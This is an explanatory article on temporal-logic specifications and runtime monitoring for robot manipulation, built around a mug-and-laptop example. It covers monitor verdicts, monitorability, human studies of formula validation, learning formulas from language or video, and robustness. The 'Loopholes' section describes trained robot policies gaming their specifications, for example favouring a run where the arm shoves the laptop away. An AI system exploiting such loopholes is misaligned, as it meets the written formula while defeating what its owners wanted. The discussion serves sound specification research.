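| Gripper closed until the mug arrives | true | true | true |
| Gripper stays closed, mug never arrives | false | true | true |
| Gripper opens, mug never arrives | false | false | true |

An arm that drops the mug on the floor and leaves it there satisfies the conditional reading, although the owner surely did not intend that outcome. The weak version is right if the rule concerns only the gripper and a separate formula requires the delivery.

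Menghi and colleagues give the strong version for both "past avoidance" and "wait". Their example of past avoidance, in words, is that a robot which enters one location should not have visited another before. This requirement applies only if the robot enters the first location, so a robot that visits only the second obeys the sentence but violates the formula. With "wait", a robot told to stay put until somebody opens a door violates the formula if nobody ever opens it, even if the robot stays put the whole time.

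Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In one of SpaTiaL's planning experiments, a robot must eventually get a green block to the right of a red and a blue one, but must not do so until the red block is above the blue one. Both versions require the red block to be above the blue one at some point, because otherwise the green block could never be moved to its goal. Neither requires the red block to stay there.

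### Triggers and the scope of "always"

"Whenever the mug is closer than 5 cm to the laptop, the arm moves it at least 10 cm away within 2 seconds" is a response requirement. The mug trace satisfies it because the mug never comes closer than 6 cm. The trace would also satisfy "whenever the mug is closer than 5 cm, the arm drops it", since an implication whose trigger never occurs is true whatever response it requires. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A verdict of "satisfied" alone does not distinguish an arm that reacted correctly twenty times from one that never had to react, so the monitor should also count how often the trigger occurred.

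In one of SpaTiaL's monitoring experiments, a person had to push coloured blocks through a passage between two blue blocks. The formula requires a coloured block to be on the passage side of a certain blue block whenever the two are close. Someone who pushed the coloured block in a wide arc around both blue blocks would satisfy this constraint without using the passage, because the block would never come close enough to trigger the condition. The printed formula also has a clause that is triggered by the second green block but restricts the position of the first.

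A response formula can be too easy to satisfy even when the trigger occurs. Under G(p → F q), where p is a request and q an answer, one answer can satisfy any number of earlier requests, so if three people call the robot at t = 0, 1 and 2, a single answer at t = 3 is enough. F(p → q) is worse, since it is true if p is false at even one moment.

The position of a bracket decides how much "always" covers. Pek and colleagues used SpaTiaL to check social distancing in drone footage recorded at 30 frames a second. They explain their first rule as follows: whenever an object is too close to another, it must keep its distance during the period from 1 to 2 seconds afterwards. The text of the article prints the rule as

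(G *close* → (G[30,60] not *close*))

By the usual convention, G applies only to the formula directly after it, so this says "if the object is always too close, then …". Their results table prints G(*close* → (G[30,60] not *close*)), which matches the explanation. The difference shows on a short trace with one observation a second and a window from 1 to 2 seconds:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
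|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *close* | true | true | true | false | false | false |

The formula "Always (*close* implies …)" fails because the object is too close at t = 0 and still is at t = 1 and 2. The formula "(Always *close*) implies …" holds vacuously because the object is not too close at t = 3, which makes the condition false.

Two further rules require an object that is too close, meaning that the bounding boxes overlap, to get away within 2 seconds or within 5 seconds. With the brackets as in the text, both rules reduce to "at some frame the object is not too close" and would give identical results. Pek and colleagues report that 43 objects satisfied the 2-second rule and 49 the 5-second rule, so the software must have used the version in the table.

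Even that version of the first rule is stricter than its explanation may suggest. Two people break it if they walk side by side for a second and a half and then part for good, because the earlier frames of their contact start a forbidden period that includes the later ones.

### Windows that run past the end

"In the tray within 5 seconds and there for at least 1 second" becomes F[0,5] G[0,1] *inside*. In the mug trace, the mug is inside at t = 4 and t = 5, so the formula holds. If the mug had first entered the tray at t = 5, deciding whether the formula holds would require an observation at t = 6. SpaTiaL's definition instead cuts off a window where the trace ends, so the single observation at t = 5 would count as a full second in the tray. Even with a longer recording, a mug that bounced out of the tray at t = 6 would pass, because the printed definition evaluates the inner G[0,1] only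 on states within the outer window, which stops at t = 5.

Cutting off a time window when the recording ends can also produce false alarms. If two pedestrians come too close in the last frame of the video, the rule that they must separate within 2 seconds fails, although they may have separated a moment later.

### Verdicts that no continuation can overturn

When a task is over, the owner wants a true-or-false verdict on the whole trace. While the robot is still working, the same calculation treats the trace so far as complete. At t = 2 it evaluates F[0,5] *inside* as false by 9 cm, although the mug arrives at t = 4, before the deadline.

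The three verdicts of an online monitor avoid this problem. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines them by what can follow a finite trace. The verdict is "satisfied" after a good prefix, which every infinite continuation turns into a satisfying run, and "violated" after a bad prefix, which every infinite continuation turns into a violating run. After any other trace it is "undecided" (Leucker and Schallhart's "inconclusive"). In one of the paper's examples, no parallel thread in a C++ program may start before initialisation has finished. The monitor reports a violation if a thread starts too early and satisfaction if initialisation finishes first, and it is undecided until one of the two happens. Requirement (c) works in the same way, with "the gripper opens" and "the mug is inside" as the two decisive events.

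Good and bad prefixes lead to exact definitions of three classes of requirement:

- A safety requirement is one for which every violating run has a bad prefix, so a violation always shows after finitely many steps.
- A co-safety requirement is one for which every satisfying run has a good prefix, so success always shows after finitely many steps.
- A liveness requirement is one that has no bad prefix at all, because any finite trace can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

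| Requirement | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| G *clear* | yes | no | safety |
| F *inside* | no | yes | co-safety and liveness |
| F[0,5] *inside* | yes, at t = 5 | yes | safety and co-safety |
| *closed* U *inside* | only if the gripper opens too early | yes | co-safety |
| G F *inside* | no | no | liveness |
| G *clear* and F *inside* | only if the mug comes too close | no | none of the three |

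"Safety" in this sense has little to do with danger. Delivering a mug within 5 seconds is a safety requirement, and so would be a rule that the arm must hit the laptop within 5 seconds. Many safety requirements can be satisfied by doing nothing. In *Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, which an algorithm satisfies trivially if no process ever uses the resource. Similarly, an arm that never picks up the mug satisfies G *clear*, as long as nobody moves the laptop towards the mug.

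In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved that every requirement on single runs combines a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. Requirement (c) splits into "*closed* W *inside*" and "F *inside*". A monitor can catch any violation of the first part, where the gripper opens early, but it can't catch a violation of the second, where the mug fails to arrive, unless the requirement has a deadline.

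### Requests, answers and deadlines

The property "every request is eventually answered", written G(request → F answer), is undecided after every finite trace, because any finite trace can be continued to satisfy it or to violate it. If an answer occurs at every further step, every request, old or new, is eventually answered, so the run satisfies the formula. If one new request arrives and no answer ever follows, the run violates it. Therefore, no finite trace is a good or bad prefix for this formula.

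The proof assumes that both continuations are possible. Someone who knows that the robot's power supply has burnt out can rule out the first, but that knowledge comes from a model of the robot, not from the formula or the trace.

If a model has finitely many complete states and a run returns to one of them, the run can repeat the same loop forever. Some model-checking methods rely on this. Bauer and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot draw the same conclusion from a repeating trace, because identical rows may come from different states. For example, an arm that has circled the table three times with the same readings may have less charge in its battery each time.

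With a deadline, the rule is a safety requirement, so every violation shows in finite time. Suppose the rule is G(button → F[0,3] *inside*) and the owner presses a "deliver" button at t = 0. In the mug trace, the mug is still outside at t = 3, so the monitor reports a violation then, and no continuation can reverse it. If the owner presses the button at t = 1 instead, the mug's arrival at t = 4 meets the deadline. But no finite trace can confirm the rule for as long as new requests may arrive. *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, extends the three verdicts to a logic with such time limits.

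The monitor can't report a missed deadline until the deadline passes. If the arm freezes at t = 0, a 3-second deadline triggers an alarm at t = 3, and a 10-second deadline triggers one at t = 10. A shorter deadline gives an earlier alarm but counts more slow deliveries as failures, such as the one at t = 4, which satisfied the rule without a deadline. To get a warning before the deadline, an engineer has to predict the arm's motion or add an intermediate requirement, for example that the mug starts moving within 1 second.

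### Which formulas are worth monitoring

Under a general test that Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed in 2006, a formula is monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". Bauer and colleagues call a trace without such a continuation an ugly prefix, because a monitor can stop there without a verdict. All safety and co-safety requirements pass the test, but G F *inside* fails it from the first step.

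Formulas that cannot be monitored are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a well-known collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors had a single state and could only output "undecided". (The article also gives the number as 44, but 43 agrees with its count of 54 monitorable formulas.) The non-monitorable formulas are still useful for model checking and planning, which use a model of all future behaviour.

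A requirement can count as monitorable even if a monitor cannot detect every violation of it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* discusses the requirement that failure never occurs and success eventually does. This requirement is monitorable by Pnueli and Zaks's definition, but not by several competing ones. It meets their definition because, after any finite trace, a failure could still occur and prove a violation. The mug task's "G *clear* and F *inside*" has the same structure. A monitor detects the arm coming too close to the laptop, but an arm that stays in a corner forever violates the requirement without triggering an alarm.

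A long run of "undecided" verdicts therefore means different things for different formulas. If the verdict stayed undecided forever, G *clear* would be satisfied but F *inside* would be violated. Bauer and colleagues construct a monitorable formula, "((p or q) U r) or G p", that an endless run of p satisfies and an endless run of q violates, although the monitor reports "undecided" at every step of both. A long run without a reported violation is therefore an argument for satisfaction only when the requirement is a safety requirement.

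### What a single trace cannot show

Some requirements concern what a robot could do, not only what it does, such as "wherever the arm is, it can still return to its rest position". Computation tree logic (CTL), the branching-time logic in Menghi and colleagues' catalogue, expresses this by combining temporal operators with "on every path" and "on some path", where a path is one possible future. If the arm never returns to rest during a run, it may have been able to but not needed to. If it does return, the run shows that a return was possible from the states it passed through on the way, but not whether one is possible from any other state.

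A run also cannot show how the robot would have reacted to an event that did not occur. If nobody reaches across the table, the trace contains no evidence about whether the arm would have stopped for a hand. An engineer can get that evidence by running a test in which a hand appears or by analyzing a model of the controller.

Other requirements, called hyperproperties, compare several runs. Suppose the owner wants repeatable deliveries, meaning that runs with the same starting positions leave the mug within 1 cm of the same spot. In one run the mug ends at x = 42 to 50, as in the trace above, and in another at x = 52 to 60. Both runs can satisfy (a), (b) and (c), but together they violate the requirement by 9 cm. A 95 percent success rate is also a requirement on a collection of runs, because a single run only succeeds or fails.

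Checking independence also requires comparing runs. If the arm's path must not depend on what the laptop's screen shows, a record of one run cannot confirm or refute this, even if it includes the screen. Two runs that differ only in the picture on the screen can refute it if the arm's paths differ. Identical paths are weaker evidence, because the requirement covers every possible picture and the two runs test only two.

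## Whether the formula says what people want

A monitor's verdict is only as useful as the formula it checks. A formula is valid for a task if it accepts the runs that the people concerned would accept and rejects those they would reject.

A formula is too weak if it accepts an unwanted run and too strong if it rejects a good one. The three requirements of the mug task are too weak because they accept the run in which the arm pours the coffee over the keyboard. They are also too strong. Suppose the arm puts the mug down 15 cm from the laptop at t = 2, takes a better grip and delivers it at t = 5. The owner would not mind, but requirement (c) fails because the gripper opened before the mug was inside the tray.

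No proof about a formula can establish that it says what its owner wants. A model checker compares a formula with a model, and other tools compare one formula with another, but the owner's intention is neither. If an engineer writes the intention down as a second formula and proves that the first implies it, the same doubt applies to the second. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them.

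The usual view is that people can judge whether a formula says what they want by reading it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked for evidence of this in papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims. Three of them cited social-science research in support, and none tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

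### How well people judge formulas

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 people. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. A case consisted of a map and an STL specification for blue's movements, and participants chose between three answers:

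- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

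Participants leaned towards approval. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it, although validity depends on all the plans. For a safety check, leaning towards approval is worse than leaning towards rejection, because it means approving formulas that permit accidents.

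Unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. Presenting the specification as indented English text or as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the text. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but those who knew formal methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

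People with training also misread temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested students in logic courses and researchers who already knew LTL. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, common errors were misunderstanding "eventually" and "until", ignoring an "always" or "eventually" in the formula, and adding one that did not belong. Participants made many of their errors when translating English into LTL and did better when translating LTL into English. They scored higher than the capture-the-flag players at judging whether a given trace satisfied a formula, which is a yes-or-no question and doesn't require thinking about every trace the formula permits.

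Hurley and colleagues tested whether practice with examples helps. They recruited 55 adults for a similar grid game, in which the blue agent has to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. A control group only gave answers, while two other groups also had to draw example runs. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the specification, and before answering "invalid", one losing run that satisfied it. In one of these two groups, a monitor rejected any run that violated the specification.

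| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs, checked by a monitor | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had at most 15 members after people who gave up were excluded, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of a few points.

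One losing run is enough to prove a specification invalid, but drawing three winning runs does not rule out a losing one. When the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but did not find the runs in which blue loses. One participant described a better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

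Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards approval. Their participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the 2023 experiment, Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of the LTL answers, and older work on another specification language. In the reanalysis, participants had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

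Both experiments used small grid worlds with stationary opponents and few experts (13 in the first, and seven who rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5 in the second). The results are evidence against the claim that formulas are easy to check, but neither experiment compared formulas with informal requirements. The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment was a rendering of the formula, so nobody knows whether the same people would have judged an ordinary written instruction more accurately.

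The goal was also unusually clear in both games. Winning has an exact definition, so on a small map a program could check whether every permitted plan wins, which the experimenters needed to score the answers. Success at a household task has no such definition. People might do worse there because the goal is vaguer, or better because they know kitchens and laptops from experience. The experiments also counted a specification as valid even if it permitted only one winning route and excluded a hundred others, so they did not test whether people notice formulas that are too strong.

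### Translating sentences into formulas

If people find it hard to write formulas, a program could write them. The older approach is to have a language model write the formula directly as a string. *NL2SpaTiaL* instead has the model turn an instruction into a tree. Each inner node is an operator, such as "always from step 5 to step 20", and each leaf is a relation, such as "the red block is above the blue block". A validator checks that every operator has the right number of parts and a possible time window. An ordinary program then prints the tree as a SpaTiaL formula, so the result is always well formed.

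The tree helps when operators are nested. In tests with 150 sentences at each difficulty level, the best model trained for the task, with 14 billion parameters, translated 99.2% of the simplest formulas correctly with trees and 97.7% with strings. For formulas up to four levels deep, its accuracy was 73.0% with trees and 58.7% with strings. GPT-5.2, given only five examples, reached 42% with trees and 18% with strings on the deepest formulas.

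Even in the best of these results, 27% of the deepest formulas are wrong. The wrong formulas are also well formed, so they produce no error message. Someone would have to find the mistake by reading the formula, and participants in the human studies lacked that skill.

The test sentences were also easier than real instructions because each was meant to contain everything in its formula, including the time windows. The researchers generated random formulas, converted them into English with fixed templates, and then had a language model paraphrase the result with the formula in view. An instruction such as "Put the mug in the tray and keep it away from the laptop" leaves out the 5 cm, the 5 seconds and the gripper. The output format requires a time window for every temporal operator, so the model would have to invent one. A high score means that the model can recover a formula from a full description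 of it, but the tests don't measure whether it can work out what a speaker meant by a vague instruction.

A correct translation can still have the wrong geometric meaning. SpaTiaL measures the distance between the outlines of two objects, but the definition of "close to" printed in *NL2SpaTiaL* uses the distance between their centres. Suppose "far from" also uses centres, with a threshold of 5 cm, and the mug is on the keyboard with its centre at (35, 35). The laptop's centre is at (27.5, 42.5), which is 10.6 cm away, so "mug far from laptop" holds. The formula would match the intended one symbol for symbol but still allow the mug to be on the keyboard, which requirement (b) is meant to prevent.

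### Extracting formulas from video

Some tasks are easier to show than to describe. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, recorded one human demonstration for each of four manipulation tasks and used vision-language models, which process both images and text, to derive formulas from the recordings. The method has four steps:

1. The model lists the events in the video and their order, using a fixed vocabulary with terms such as "grasped", "released" and "at goal". If something important does not fit the vocabulary, the model has to report a missing concept instead of inventing a term.
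2. A second query turns this list into a set of STL formulas, with all distances and deadlines left open.
3. Software fills in the numbers from successful runs of the robot. For "near", it might choose a distance that 95% of the measured values do not exceed.
4. The software tests each formula on other successful runs and keeps it if roughly nine in ten of them satisfy it.

The remaining formulas then score the robot's behaviour during training. In simulation, policies trained this way met the benchmark's own success condition at some point in 85.8% of episodes and still met it at the end in 67.0%. Policies trained with the benchmark's hand-designed scores reached 81.5% and 59.5%. Policies trained with scoring code that a language model wrote from a text description reached 65.0% and 42.3%.

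These numbers measure how useful the formulas are for training, not whether they match what the demonstrator had in mind. The fourth step doesn't settle this either, because it uses only successful runs. A formula that is too strong fails when good runs violate it, but a formula that is too weak always passes, even one that every possible run satisfies. To detect weak formulas, the test would have to include failed runs that the formula should reject.

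The result also depends on which model proposes the formulas. From a video of a dog running on a treadmill, GPT-5.6 proposed 11 formulas for a four-legged robot, of which four passed the screening. Qwen 3.8 proposed 15, of which seven passed, and Gemini 3.1 proposed six, all of which passed. The simulated robots trained with the GPT-5.6 and Qwen formulas kept to the commanded speed in every trial from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second, while the one trained with the Gemini formulas failed every trial at 1.9 metres per second and above. Other settings also differed between the three, so the formulas may not be the only cause. The screening runs went no faster than 1.6 metres per second, so they could not have revealed these failures.

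A video shows what somebody did but not why. If a person carries a mug past a laptop and stays 6 cm from it, the recording is consistent with a rule to stay at least 5 cm away, a rule to stay at least 6 cm away, or no rule at all.

### Learning formulas from demonstrations

Liu and colleagues proposed an earlier way of learning from video in 2020, using their graph-based logic. Their algorithm starts with simple spatial statements and combines them into larger ones. It then adds temporal formulas based on what must hold before an action and what follows from it. A planning program proposes a sequence of learned actions, and a verifier checks whether the robot can carry it out. They evaluated the system on a table-setting example. Even with perfect detection, if the fork reaches the table before the cup in every video, there is no way to tell from the videos whether that order is a rule or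 a habit.

Real recordings also contain sensor errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for a limited number of wrong entries in each trace. The mug trace has three predicates and six rows, so it contains 18 truth values. If at most one is wrong, the true trace is one of 19 candidates, and if at most two are wrong, it is one of 172. The method searches for the shortest LTL formula that fits at least one candidate for each demonstration, except for a tolerated share of demonstrations. It uses examples of both wanted and unwanted behaviour, so it can penalise formulas that are too weak.

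To test the method, Fahim and colleagues generated traces from known formulas, introduced errors into the traces and compared the learned formula with the original. These are five of the ten cases:

| Original formula | Learned formula | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| G((*hot* and *occupied*) → X *cooling*) | G(*cooling* → *occupied*) | the implication runs the other way |
| G(p → G q) | G(p → q) | q no longer has to last |
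| G not p | not p | only the first step counts |
| F p | p | p has to hold immediately |
| F q → (p U q) | p U q | q now has to happen |

None of the ten learned formulas is equivalent to its original. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary but judge the learned formulas closer to the originals than those from an older method, which often lost the temporal operators. The differences would matter in use, because an air conditioner that never switches on satisfies the learned rule in the first row, however hot or crowded the room is. If G *clear* lost its temporal operator and became *clear*, the arm would have to keep its distance from the laptop only at t = 0.

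### Loopholes

People leave many requirements out of a specification because other people take them for granted. For example, nobody tells a guest to keep a coffee cup upright. A robot can then satisfy every written clause in a way that defeats the specification's purpose, which is called a loophole.

For example, the arm could close its gripper on air and knock the mug into the tray, leaving it on its side. The gripper stays closed until the mug arrives, so requirement (c) holds. If the mug slides along the path in the trace, (a) and (b) hold too. At t = 4, a 10 cm tall mug lying along the x-axis would cover x from 41 to 51 and y from 13 to 21, with the same 1 cm margin inside the tray as before.

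An engineer can close a loophole with another clause, but the new clause usually has a weakness of its own:

| Unwanted run | Added clause | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The arm tips the mug | The mug is always upright | A sudden jolt can still spill the coffee |
| The gripper knocks the mug into the tray | The mug stays within 1 cm of the gripper until it is inside | The gripper can push the mug along without holding it |
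| The arm's elbow pushes the laptop off the table | The laptop never moves | The clause fails when the owner moves the laptop |
| The mug bounces out of the tray | Once inside, the mug stays inside | The clause fails when the owner picks up the mug to drink |

The first of these clauses also requires a tilt sensor, since the mug trace has no column for tilt.

Loopholes matter more when a training procedure uses the formula as its target. A person who programs the arm by hand takes ordinary care with laptops and coffee. Training favours runs with high scores, and a score that comes only from the formula doesn't reflect that care. The robustness of (a) and (b) together is the smaller of their two values. The mug trace has 2 cm for (a) and 1 cm for (b), so the combined value is 1 cm. If the arm's elbow shoves the laptop 10 cm away from the robot between t = 1 and t = 2, the smallest distance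 between mug and laptop becomes 12 cm, at t = 1, and the robustness of (b) rises to 7 cm. The combined value is then 2 cm, so a procedure that maximises it would favour the run with the shove.

Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming. It occurs only if the procedure finds the loophole during training, and a policy that starts by imitating careful people may never try it.

One of Atasever and colleagues' simulated tasks comes close to a documented case of a formula that doesn't say what people want. A robot arm has to stand a tall, narrow peg on end, and the formulas taken from the video require the robot to let go of it. The software had fitted a tolerance of 15.9 degrees for "upright", but this peg tips over at 11.8 degrees. A peg that leans by 14 degrees therefore counts as upright but falls when the gripper opens. The trained policy met the benchmark's condition at some point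 in 59% of episodes but at the end in only 5%, because it often released the peg before the peg had settled.

Atasever and colleagues trace this failure to the loose tolerance. A tighter tolerance might not have been enough. Without its deadlines, one of the candidate formulas reads:

F(*upright* and F(*released* and F *still*))

The formula sets the order of the three events, but it doesn't require the peg to remain upright. The peg can stand upright in the gripper, topple on release and end up lying still on the table, and the run will satisfy the formula if it meets the deadlines. "F G(*upright* and *released* and *still*)" would require all three conditions to hold at once from some point until the end.

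Atasever and colleagues do not describe the policy as gaming its specification, and a policy that had failed to learn a difficult release could produce similar figures. The benchmark's condition also has a gap, because it accepts a peg that the gripper is still holding. With the hand-designed scores, policies met that condition at some point in 98% of episodes and at the end of 47%.

### The case for explicit formulas

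Defenders of formal specification can use the peg example as evidence. Atasever and colleagues found the likely fault by comparing two numbers, 15.9 and 11.8, and anyone who agrees with their diagnosis can change the first. They point out that when a score comes from the visual similarity between a run and a video, it can be hard to tell why the run received it. Similarly, critics could find the misplaced brackets in published formulas, such as the social-distancing rule for drone footage, only because the formulas were printed. An aim that exists only in an engineer's head or in the weights of a neural network is much harder to check.

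An explicit formula can also be tested on examples. The owner could label a dozen recorded runs as acceptable or unacceptable and have a monitor evaluate the formula on each. The run in which the arm puts the mug down to improve its grip would show that (c) is too strong, and the run with the knocked mug that the three requirements together are too weak. After each repair, the owner can rerun the monitor on all the runs to check that the change has not broken an earlier result.

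This reply is sound, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right examples. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs next to the formula. They also suggest asking people to choose between several formulas instead of approving one, which might reduce the bias towards approval. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program generate runs that barely satisfy the formula, since these may be the doubtful cases. Neither paper tests these ideas.

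Runs with small margins would help the owner decide whether 5 cm is the right distance, because one of them would show the mug passing the laptop at exactly 5 cm. These runs are less likely to reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, a search for small margins would miss the run in which the elbow shoves the laptop, because that run has a larger combined margin than the careful run. The participant who imagined a robot that was trying to lose had a better chance of finding that run.

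## How a monitor computes its verdict while the robot moves

The earlier verdicts on the mug task used all six rows at once. A monitor on a working robot receives one row at a time and must process each before the next arrives. For true-or-false formulas, it can rewrite the formula after every state or follow an automaton built beforehand. For formulas with margins, it computes a number called robustness.

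### Rewriting the formula after each state

Formula progression replaces the formula, after every state, with a formula that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, used it for unmanned helicopters that deliver food and medical supplies after a disaster. The rules are short:

- A predicate becomes "true" or "false", depending on the current state.
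- For "and", "or" and "not", the monitor rewrites each part and simplifies the result. For example, "true and p" becomes p, and "false and p" becomes "false".
- p U q becomes "q, or (p and (p U q))". The monitor evaluates the first q and the first p now and keeps the bracketed "p U q" for the next state.
- A time window moves closer by the time between two states.

Requirement (c), *closed* U *inside*, goes through the mug trace as follows:

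| t (s) | *inside* | *closed* | After inserting the values | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | false | true | false or (true and (*closed* U *inside*)) | *closed* U *inside* |
| 4 | true | true | true or (true and (*closed* U *inside*)) | true |

At t = 4 nothing remains to check, so the monitor reports that (c) holds. If the gripper had opened at t = 3, the formula would have become "false or (false and …)", which simplifies to "false", and the monitor would have reported a violation at once.

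When a task has a deadline, the remaining formula also includes the time left. F[0,5] *inside* becomes F[0,4] *inside* after the first state and F[0,3] *inside* after the second. If the mug never arrives, the window expires after t = 5. The printed algorithm replaces an expired window with "false" only when it processes the next state, so the alarm comes one sample late, which is one second for the mug and a tenth of a second for the helicopters. An extra simplification rule would remove the delay.

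The remaining formula can grow. Under G(button → F[0,3] *inside*), presses at t = 0 and t = 1 leave the original rule plus two obligations after t = 1, F[0,1] *inside* and F[0,2] *inside*. Kvarnström and colleagues keep only the obligation with the shorter deadline, because meeting it also meets the longer one.

Their claim that progression returns "false" as soon as a violation is unavoidable is too strong for the simplification rules they list. No run can satisfy "G *closed* and F not *closed*", but none of those rules reduces this contradiction to "false". While the gripper stays closed, progression therefore returns the same formula after every state. The monitor reports a violation only when the gripper opens, which may never happen.

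The method needs little computing power. Kvarnström and colleagues tested it on the class of 1.4 GHz processor that their helicopter carries, with a new state arriving every 100 ms. One test formula required that a predicate never be false for more than a second. Even with the least favourable sequence of states, the processor could monitor about 2,500 copies of this formula at once, or 125 copies with 5% of its capacity. It could monitor about 1,500 copies of a longer formula, which also required the predicate to stay true for a second after becoming true again. The tests supplied the predicate's truth value directly, so they did not include retrieving and processing sensor data, where the researchers expected any bottleneck to occur.

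A robot can also add a formula during a mission. When the helicopter starts to pick up a box, the monitor receives a new formula requiring the box to be attached within 5 seconds and to stay attached for at least 1 second. This formula would make no sense during the rest of the flight.

### Following an automaton

An engineer can instead have software work out all possible remaining formulas before the robot starts. For (c) there are only three, "*closed* U *inside*", "true" and "false". They become the states of an automaton, here named "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated":

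| Current state | Observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | *inside* is true | satisfied |
| waiting | *inside* is false, *closed* is true | waiting |
| waiting | both are false | violated |
| satisfied or violated | anything | no change |

On the mug trace, the automaton stays in "waiting" from t = 0 to t = 3 and moves to "satisfied" at t = 4. Each step takes one table lookup, however long the robot has been working. If the task ends while the automaton is still in "waiting", the complete trace violates (c) because the mug never arrived.

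Most of the computation goes into building the table, which in the worst case can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Pek and colleagues build such automata for planning with SpaTiaL. They treat every spatial relation as a true-or-false statement and pass the temporal part to an existing program, MONA. For a table-setting task with five "eventually" goals in any order, the automaton has 33 states. This matches the 32 combinations of finished and unfinished goals plus an initial state, so a sixth goal would roughly double the number. MONA needs only milliseconds for their formulas, but those formulas leave out time windows and the operator "next".

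Time windows require an automaton with a clock. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate STL into a type of automaton that can split into copies, each with its own clock, and use it to train controllers. For the button rule, each press would start a copy with its clock at zero, and the mug would have to arrive before that clock passes 3 seconds. The list of copies and clock readings compactly records what the robot still has to do, information that the objects' current positions do not contain.

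### Robustness and what it tolerates

A true-or-false monitor gives the same verdict for a mug that passed the laptop at 6 cm and one that passed at 60 cm. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced a formula's truth value with a number called robustness, and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler developed the idea for STL in 2010. Robustness combines the predicates' margins by the rules given earlier for SpaTiaL, taking the minimum for "and" and "always" and the maximum for "or" and "eventually".

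| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of *inside* (cm) | -26 | -18 | -9 | -3 | 1 | 2 | (a): maximum, 2 |
| Margin of *clear* (cm) | 15 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | (b): minimum, 1 |

The robustness of "(a) and (b)" is 1 cm, the smaller of 2 cm and 1 cm. Requirement (c) also involves *closed*, which has no natural margin because the table records only "open" or "closed". One convention is to give it plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. Requirement (c) then has a robustness of 2 cm, from the mug's position at t = 5.

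A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. This result, the soundness theorem, also covers nearby traces. If the robustness has absolute value r, the verdict stays the same as long as every margin changes by less than r at every step. This holds because changing every input of a minimum or maximum by less than r changes the result by less than r, and reversing the sign does not affect the size of the change. For "(a) and (b)", every margin in all six rows could therefore be wrong by any amount less than 1 cm, and both requirements would still hold.

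At exactly zero the theorem gives no answer, so each language needs a convention, such as SpaTiaL's rule that zero counts as satisfied.

The tolerance applies to margins, and errors in the positions used to compute them can add up. If the camera places the mug 0.6 cm too far from the laptop and the laptop 0.6 cm too far from the mug, the measured distance is 1.2 cm too large. The true distance is then 4.8 cm when the reading is 6 cm, and (b) fails although each position was wrong by less than 1 cm.

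The tolerance does not cover delays either. If everything in the mug trace happens one second later, the margin of *inside* at t = 4 drops from 1 to -3 cm. This change is larger than the robustness of (a), so the theorem does not guarantee the verdict, although the mug still arrives at t = 5. A delay of two seconds makes (a) fail. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) separately measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

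Robustness can also understate how much disturbance it would take to change a verdict. No disturbance could make "the mug is inside the tray or it is not" false, but its robustness at t = 4 is only 1 cm, the larger of 1 cm and -1 cm.

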